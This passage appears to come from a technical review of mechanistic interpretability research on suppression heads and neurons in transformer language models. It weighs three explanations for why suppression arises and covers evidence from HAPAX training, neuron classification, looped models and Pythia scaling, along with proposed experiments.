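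One experiment compared an ordinary model with a HAPAX model, both trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens with the settings used for Pythia. For the HAPAX model, a mask removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, and copying became much weaker. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, with equally many tokens removed at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop was caused by which tokens were removed, not how many.

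If suppressing heads exist to correct copying, there should be less suppression when copying is weaker. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy. Two of the ten suppressed that token in the ordinary model, compared with six in the HAPAX model, where copying was weaker.

Suppression therefore became more common among these heads, which seems to contradict the first explanation. But besides weakening copying, the mask removes the cases where an earlier continuation turns out to be right and keeps the cases where it is wrong. Suppose the model has learned from first mentions that "York" follows "New" 60% of the time. When "New" appears again after "New York", the position counts towards the loss only if the next token isn't "York". The loss then pushes the logit of "York" down with a strength of 0.6 and never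 pushes it up.

HAPAX therefore rewards suppression directly. The overprediction to be corrected can come from ordinary knowledge of word pairs, without any copying head. This fits the more general version of the first explanation, in which training lowers whatever the rest of the network overpredicts. It also shows that heads can suppress a repeated continuation without strong inductive copying. Consistent with this, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated passages of natural text fell during training.

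The count of heads is weak evidence by itself. If the mask had no effect and the heads were independent, a difference at least as large as six against two would arise about one time in six. The HAPAX heads also attended less reliably to the relevant token. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever passed 80% on this measure, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The main comparison used one run of each kind. It also doesn't show when the suppressing heads formed or whether they respond to a prediction, as L10H7 does.

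Another of their experiments suggests how a head's sign might be settled. They took a layer's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which carried information about the previous token, and put it into the untrained model. The highest score for induction-like attention rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest at the end of training. If some heads start with a slight tendency to attend to the earlier continuation, the loss may mainly determine whether they learn to raise or lower its probability. That would explain how similar attention patterns can serve copying in one model and suppression in another, but Şahin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

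*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) used a method called Bi-Induct to add short copying exercises to ordinary training text. Here "anti-induction" means copying backwards, so that "A B C D E" continues as "E D C B A". Anti-induction scores stayed near zero even in models that had practised this, which shows that the models didn't readily learn to copy in reverse. The term sounds like suppression, but the result has no bearing on it, because a suppression head would make the token after an earlier match less likely.

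The models trained on forward copying could still be useful. This training reliably made induction heads more active in models of 130 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation. If suppression is a response to copying that is too strong for natural text, these models should have stronger suppressing heads than the ones trained on natural text alone. Someone could test this by comparing the existing models.

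### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No experiment so far has separately varied the reliability of copying, the width of the network and the sign of attention. Researchers could do this in a small model, which would need at least two layers of attention heads. It would also need separate embedding and unembedding matrices and training without dropout, so that neither GPT-2's shared embedding matrix nor its dropout could explain the result.

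The training data could contain two kinds of passage, with a marker at the point of prediction to tell them apart. In one kind, a word that has already appeared is more likely than usual to come next, and in the other it is less likely. The marker would give a single head the information it needs to copy in one case and suppress in the other. The three explanations predict different changes from this starting point.

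| Change | First explanation: correcting copying | Second explanation: cleaning up interference | Third explanation: separate parts are easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make copying equally reliable in both kinds of passage | Suppressing heads disappear | Suppression of overlapping tokens remains | Suppressing heads disappear |
| Make the stream and the heads wide enough to give each token its own dimension | Little change | Suppression of overlapping tokens disappears | Little change |
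| Allow negative attention weights | Suppression remains, in one head or two | Suppression remains | One head both copies and suppresses |

The first and third explanations predict the same result for two of the three changes, and only negative attention tests whether the jobs need separate heads. Even with that change, the heads might stay separate because training didn't find the merged solution. To check this, some runs could start from a head built by hand to do both jobs. If gradient descent left that head intact, separate heads elsewhere would probably be due to the merged solution being hard to find. If it split the head in two, that would be evidence that gradient descent favors modularity.

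Freezing the copying head would give a sharper test of the first explanation. In the earlier example, a repeated word's logit should rise by 3 in one kind of text and by 1 in the other. If the copying head is frozen so that it always adds 3, a second head should learn to subtract 2 in the second kind. If it is frozen at 1, a second head should learn to add 2 in the first kind. If it is frozen at 2, the rest of the network has to add 1 in the first kind and subtract 1 in the second. That would probably take two more heads with ordinary attention, but a single head with signed attention could do both.

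Testing every combination of the three changes gives eight conditions, and ten random seeds for each would take 80 runs. That is feasible for models the size of the letter-sequence transformers.

For full-sized language models, the most useful run might be the reverse of HAPAX. The loss would include positions where copying an earlier continuation gives the right token and ignore those where it gives the wrong one. A control run would mask the same number of positions at random. Copying should become stronger, while its mistakes would no longer affect the loss. Suppressing heads should become rare if they form to correct those mistakes, but remain or grow if they form for some other reason whenever copying is strong.

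## Where in the layers does suppression sit, and which explanation predicts that?

The explanations also make different predictions about depth, and researchers can check these in finished models without new training runs.

| | Where suppression should sit | What should happen as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation: correcting copying | After the copying heads and close to the output | Suppression rises or falls with the amount of excess copying |
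| Second explanation: cleaning up interference | Wherever overlapping features disturb one another, most of all just before the unembedding | Suppression weakens as the residual stream gets wider |
| Third explanation: separate parts are easier | Anywhere after the components it responds to | No prediction |

A correction works best after all the copying heads have written to the residual stream. Interference can occur at any depth, but it should be worst at the unembedding, where the directions for the whole vocabulary share that stream. Interference should also be weaker in wider models, because doubling the width cuts the typical overlap between two random directions by about 30%.

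Late suppression would therefore fit all three explanations. Measuring what the late components remove, and how much they remove at different model sizes, would better distinguish them.

### Prediction neurons come before suppression neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) sorts MLP neurons by their direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. It uses five GPT-2 Medium models with the same 24-layer design and training data but different random starting weights. In the paper's terms, a prediction neuron raises the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others almost unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for example all tokens that contain an open parenthesis.

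They found these neurons automatically using two statistics, skew and kurtosis. If we rescale a neuron's effects so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, skew is the average of their cubes and kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers. The table gives both for some invented neurons, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Effect on the vocabulary | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
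| Bell-shaped, with no special tokens | 0 | 3 |
| Raises 250 tokens equally, leaves the rest | 14 | 198 |
| Lowers 250 tokens equally, leaves the rest | −14 | 198 |
| Raises half the tokens, lowers the other half | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis means that a neuron affects a few tokens much more than the others, and the sign of the skew shows whether it raises or lowers their logits. Adding the same amount to every effect changes neither the kurtosis nor the skew, so suppression here means lowering a token's logit relative to the average. The sign is informative in GPT-2 because its neurons' activations rarely go far below zero.

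Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, until the balance shifts suddenly to suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was very similar in all five GPT-2 models. Gurnee and colleagues also found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia models don't share an embedding matrix between input and output as GPT-2 does, so that sharing can't be the cause.

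The suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years therefore often suppresses the correct answer, much as L10H7 does on many completions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same sets of tokens, which they take as evidence that the model combines many neurons, each with its own errors, into a better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next.

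A neuron that lowers all year tokens by a similar amount fits the correction of overconfidence better than it fits spill-over cleanup. Suppose copying "1969" also raises "1970". The neuron lowers both, so it can make the model less sure that a year comes next, but it can't remove the unwanted boost to "1970" alone. It could undo spill-over from an unrelated word onto years, but then it should be active mainly when the next token isn't a year.

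### Residual sharpening

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the same method to eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers, peaked about 85% of the way through the model, and then became rarer. In every model, suppression neurons were densest in the final layers.

"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" proposes that transformers work in four stages. The early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, the next layers build features of the text, and the layers after the midpoint turn those features into candidate next tokens. The paper calls the last stage residual sharpening, and suggests that it removes features the model no longer needs, which would add noise to the prediction. It presents the stages as a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries between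 them.

The intermediate prediction keeps approaching the final one after prediction neurons become less common, in some models faster than before. Something other than prediction neurons must therefore cause much of this late change. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons might be deleting earlier features, lowering the probability of tokens that can't come next, or calibrating the model's confidence. Deletion fits the second explanation, calibration fits the first, and lowering the probability of impossible tokens could fit either.

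Given their position, these neurons are unlikely to be deleting information to free space for later layers. A component in the last layer can't do this, since only the unembedding reads the stream after it. It could still be deleting leftover information that would distort the scores.

Suppression can make a prediction flatter or sharper depending on which token it lowers, so entropy gives some indication of which tokens the late layers lower. In the three-word example of "love", "war" and "hate", the entropy starts at 0.83. Lowering the logit of the most likely word, "love", by 2 raises the entropy to 0.98, while lowering the logit of the least likely word, "hate", by 2 reduces it to 0.65.

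If the late layers mainly corrected overconfidence, entropy should rise towards the end. Lad and colleagues found that it sometimes does in Pythia, and they suggest that the late layers are making overconfident predictions less confident. But the rise isn't general enough to show that most late suppression corrects overconfidence. Entropy also depends on everything else those layers do, including further promotion and the effect of neurons that shrink all the logits at once.

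### Neurons that write against what they read

A suppression neuron makes particular tokens less likely, regardless of what activates it. Gerstner and Schütze classified gated neurons differently, by comparing what each one reads with what it writes. An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron writes against the direction it detects. Depletion is closer to the kind of deletion described in the second explanation.

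In the early-middle layers of all twelve models studied, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen, the median neuron writes partly along the direction it reads. In the last few layers, it writes partly against that direction. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a quarter of all neurons write mostly along or against a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which reinforce a direction only when a second signal is also present. The late layers contain relatively few neurons that clearly write along or against what they read, but those few are often depletion neurons, which write against it.

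Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening, and they plan to test this by ablation. The only evidence so far is that the neurons and the sharpening appear at similar depths.

One of Gerstner and Schütze's examples does look like interference cleanup. Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, depletes the direction of "again". It is often strongly active where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead", and they suggest it may prevent the model from predicting the similar word "again". At other times the residual stream points away from "again" in unrelated texts, and the neuron pushes it back toward "again". They suspect these cases arise because directions in the stream happen to overlap.

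If this is right, the same neuron cancels unwanted promotion of "again" in some texts and unwanted suppression of it in others. This kind of cleanup requires both raising and lowering tokens, so it doesn't by itself explain a component like L10H7, which mainly lowers them. The neuron is also a single case, chosen because its effect on the vocabulary was especially clear.

Depletion neurons sit at different depths in different types of model. Gerstner and Schütze point out that in GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, they lie mostly in the earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues had found that GPT-2 neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors tend to be active very often and lie mainly in the first quarter of the network. In OPT, the neurons that detect "weather" and then lower it are also in the first half.

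GPT-2 therefore seems to do much of this writing against its own input in its early layers, but to have most of its suppression neurons in its final layers. If both existed for the same reason, to clear the residual stream, we would expect them at similar depths. More likely, the early neurons remove information about the current token, while the late ones adjust predictions the model has already formed.

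### Models that reuse their layers

In an ordinary transformer, the last layers are also the closest to the output, so we can't tell whether suppression depends on a layer's place in the stack or its distance from the output. Looped models partly separate the two by running the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times. Ouro 1.4B, for example, runs a block of 24 layers four times, for a total of 96 steps of computation.

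In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four looped models and found that each loop tends to repeat the stages an ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. The exception was Huginn-0125, whose attention patterns didn't match those of any ordinary model they knew of.

The logit lens was applied after every step to track the models' predictions as they answered multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy generally increased towards the end of the block. In Ouro, the early layers of each later loop turn the residual stream back into a form that the unembedding decodes less accurately, so accuracy falls and then recovers. A version of Llama converted to looping has separate layers after the loop. These layers perform the final stage, while the loop repeats the middle stages.

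The final stage therefore seems to depend on how close a layer is to an output, not on how many steps the model has already taken. Ouro's repeated final stage fits this, because its training loss includes a prediction from every loop. But accuracy can rise because layers promote the right answer or suppress wrong ones, so this result doesn't show where suppression happens. If suppression belongs to the final stage, it should appear near the end of every loop in Ouro and mostly after the loop in the converted Llama.

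Looped models could also be used to test how much the order of layers matters. In an ordinary transformer, a head in layer 3 can never respond to copying in layer 20, but in Ouro it can do so one loop later. If suppressing heads are still concentrated near the end of Ouro's block, the reason must be something other than having to come after the copying heads, such as being close to the output.

### Not every suppressing head is near the end

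The heads studied individually are more spread out across the layers than the neurons. Researchers number layers from zero, so L10H7 is in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 Small. Dahiya and Blondin, who replaced one head's output at a time to find the main suppressing heads in Pythia, use the same numbering.

| Head | Model | Position | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | GPT-2 Small | 11th of 12 | 1 |
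| L11H10 | GPT-2 Small | 12th of 12 | 0 |
| L19H1 | GPT-2 Medium | 20th of 24 | 4 |
| L8H9 | Pythia 160M | 9th of 12 | 3 |
| L12H12 | Pythia 410M | 13th of 24 | 11 |
| L11H0 | Pythia 1B | 12th of 16 | 4 |

All six are in the second half of their networks, but L12H12 is only just past the midpoint. It also has a substantial effect. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the logit difference on the indirect object task fell by 1.76, from 3.09. The first explanation predicts a correction near the output, so it doesn't easily explain a head followed by eleven layers in which the error could return. The third explanation is consistent with L12H12's position, because it only requires the head to come after the components it responds to.

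The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the heads do different jobs. On this task, the two GPT-2 Small heads suppress the correct name, while the other four suppress the wrong one. Suppressing a wrong name in the middle of the network could help later layers that use the candidates. Reducing the model's confidence in its answer makes more sense once that answer is nearly settled. The table also lists only the strongest or best-known heads, so it doesn't show how suppression is distributed across all the layers.

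### Suppression and overshoot in larger models

The best evidence on how suppression changes with model size comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a study of why compression can harm larger language models more. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured copying and suppression on the indirect object task in six Pythia models.

They looked for copy suppression heads by testing the weights much as McDougall and colleagues had done for L10H7, this time on 2,048 randomly chosen tokens. For each head, they measured how often it lowers the token it attends to and how often it attends to the token being predicted, counting the top five in both cases. A head's score was the smaller of the two shares, and they used the two highest-scoring heads in each model. They then defined

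standing suppression = −(sum of these heads' direct effects on the logit difference)

Standing suppression is how much the two heads reduce the correct name's lead over the other name in normal operation. In the 410-million-parameter model it was about 1.1, or 25% of the final lead of 4.31. Without the two heads' direct effects, the lead would have been about 5.4, so they cancel roughly a fifth of it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, standing suppression was only 0.2, or 5% of the final lead of 4.32. The final leads are almost equal, so the larger model's weaker suppression isn't merely the result of a smaller lead.

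Gupta and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the lead from layer to layer. In the four smaller models, the average lead rises above its final value and then falls back, which they call an overshoot. In the two largest models, the lead is highest at the output.

| Pythia model | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
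| Layers | 24 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Final lead of the correct name | 4.31 | 5.05 | 4.21 | 4.30 | 3.95 | 4.32 |
| Overshoot in the intermediate layers | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

They hypothesise that smaller models copy the answer too strongly and rely on later heads to reduce the excess, while larger models form the answer in more specialised ways and need less correction. This is a version of the first explanation, and the behaviour of the suppressing heads fits it. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest copying heads from the 410M model, its standing suppression almost disappeared. Suppression also weakened when they removed the copying heads' output only from the suppressing heads' input, so the suppressing heads are responding to that output.

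They then checked whether overshoot and suppression develop together during training, using about ten checkpoints for each of four models (410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B). They identified the suppressing heads separately at each checkpoint. Standing suppression broadly followed the overshoot. Both grew in some periods, levelled off or declined after an earlier rise in others, and stayed weak in some cases.

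### What else could produce this pattern

Overshoot and suppression would be somewhat correlated even if neither caused the other to develop, because the final lead equals the intermediate lead plus whatever the later layers add or subtract. Suppose the lead is 5.4 after one layer, and two later heads together subtract 1.1 while nothing else changes. The final lead is then 4.3, and the logit lens shows an overshoot of 1.1. A head that reduces the lead late in the network creates an overshoot in the layers before it, whatever its function, unless other late components make up the difference.

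Evidence that excess copying came first would be more convincing. Researchers could look for checkpoints where the lead is already too large but the suppressing heads are still inactive, or they could prevent those heads from developing and see whether the excess still appears. Gupta and colleagues say that their checkpoints show an association and don't establish that suppression develops to correct the excess.

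Overshoot also differs from overconfidence. It might come from a copying rule that is too strong for ordinary text, but this task can't show that, because the copied name is always right.

Whether there is an overshoot depends on what we compare the correct name with. When Gupta and colleagues compared its logit with the average of all the other logits, instead of with the other name's logit, the difference was largest at the final layer in all six models. Both results can be true. Suppose that at an intermediate layer the correct name is 10 above the average and the other name is 4 above it, and that at the output they are 12 and 8 above it. The correct name has risen relative to the average, but its lead over the other name has fallen from 6 to 4. So the late layers as a whole don't suppress the correct name relative to the average logit. Some heads do, but other components outweigh them.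 Part of the apparent fall in the lead also comes from the way the logit lens rescales the residual stream at each layer.

The second explanation can also account for the trend across sizes. The 12B model's stream is five times as wide as the 410M model's, so the typical overlap between two random directions falls from 0.031 to 0.014. If suppression cleaned up interference, the larger model would need less suppression. Interference might also cause the overshoot, by making copying less precise in a narrow stream. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, and only the 2.8B model, which has the narrower stream, overshoots. But the 6.9B model also has more parameters and predicts text better, so researchers would need to compare models that predict equally well but differ in width to separate the effect of width from that of general ability.

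Some evidence suggests that width alone doesn't determine the amount of suppression. Lad and colleagues found that suppression neurons make up as much as 25% of a layer in the Phi models, and that these specialised neurons are three to seven times as dense as in Pythia. Yet Phi-2 and Pythia 2.8B have the same number of layers and the same width. The two families learned from very different text, which might matter more. However, this comparison counts neurons and doesn't measure how much they suppress.

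The decline in standing suppression may also be partly due to Gupta and colleagues using two suppressing heads at every model size, although the 410M model has 384 heads and the 12B model has 1,440. Other functions do spread across more heads in larger models. For example, by their criteria, 98 heads help retrieve the name in the 410M model and 389 in the 12B model. If suppression spreads out in the same way, as McDougall and colleagues suggested for Llama 2, two heads capture a smaller share of it in the larger model.

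The pattern comes from one trained model of each size, tested on sentences built from 30 templates. A related measurement in the OPT family also showed that suppressing heads compensated less for lost copying in larger models, so the decline may not be specific to Pythia. But the comparison between overshoot and suppression comes only from Pythia.

### Reading through the unembedding favours late suppression

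Much of this evidence comes from applying the unembedding to a component's output, a method that is less reliable in early layers. For example, a neuron in layer 5 might weaken the representation of a word in a form that only layers 6 to 10 use. Its effect on the logits would look small and scattered, with low kurtosis, so neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Lad and colleagues would have counted it as a suppression neuron.

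Gupta and colleagues' results show how much measuring only direct effects can miss. They removed copying heads that together contributed about 0.8 to the correct name's lead, then measured how much less the suppressing heads subtracted directly from that lead. In a separate test, they kept the heads that would normally compensate from doing so by fixing their outputs at the original values. Comparing the results with and without the suppressing heads also fixed shows how much their response affects the final lead.

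| Pythia model | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in direct suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss of lead when the suppressing heads can't respond | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The suppressing heads in the 1B model hardly responded to the damage when measured by direct effects alone, yet holding them fixed made that model lose more of its lead than any other model did. Most of their influence probably passes through later components. In all six models, the full effect is larger than the direct one. The full effect still tends to be smaller in bigger models, but it declines much less regularly than one would expect from the figures for 410M and 12B.

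The method that depends least on the unembedding also found suppression furthest from the output. This was Dahiya and Blondin's replacement test, which includes effects through later layers and identified L12H12, in the middle of the 410M model. Measuring the total effect of every head and neuron might reveal much more suppression in middle layers.

However, this bias can't easily explain why suppression neurons appear in later layers than prediction neurons. Researchers identify both kinds through the unembedding, so both should become easier to detect in later layers to the same degree. If the method alone produced the pattern, the number of prediction neurons would also keep increasing up to the last layer, but it peaks earlier and then declines.
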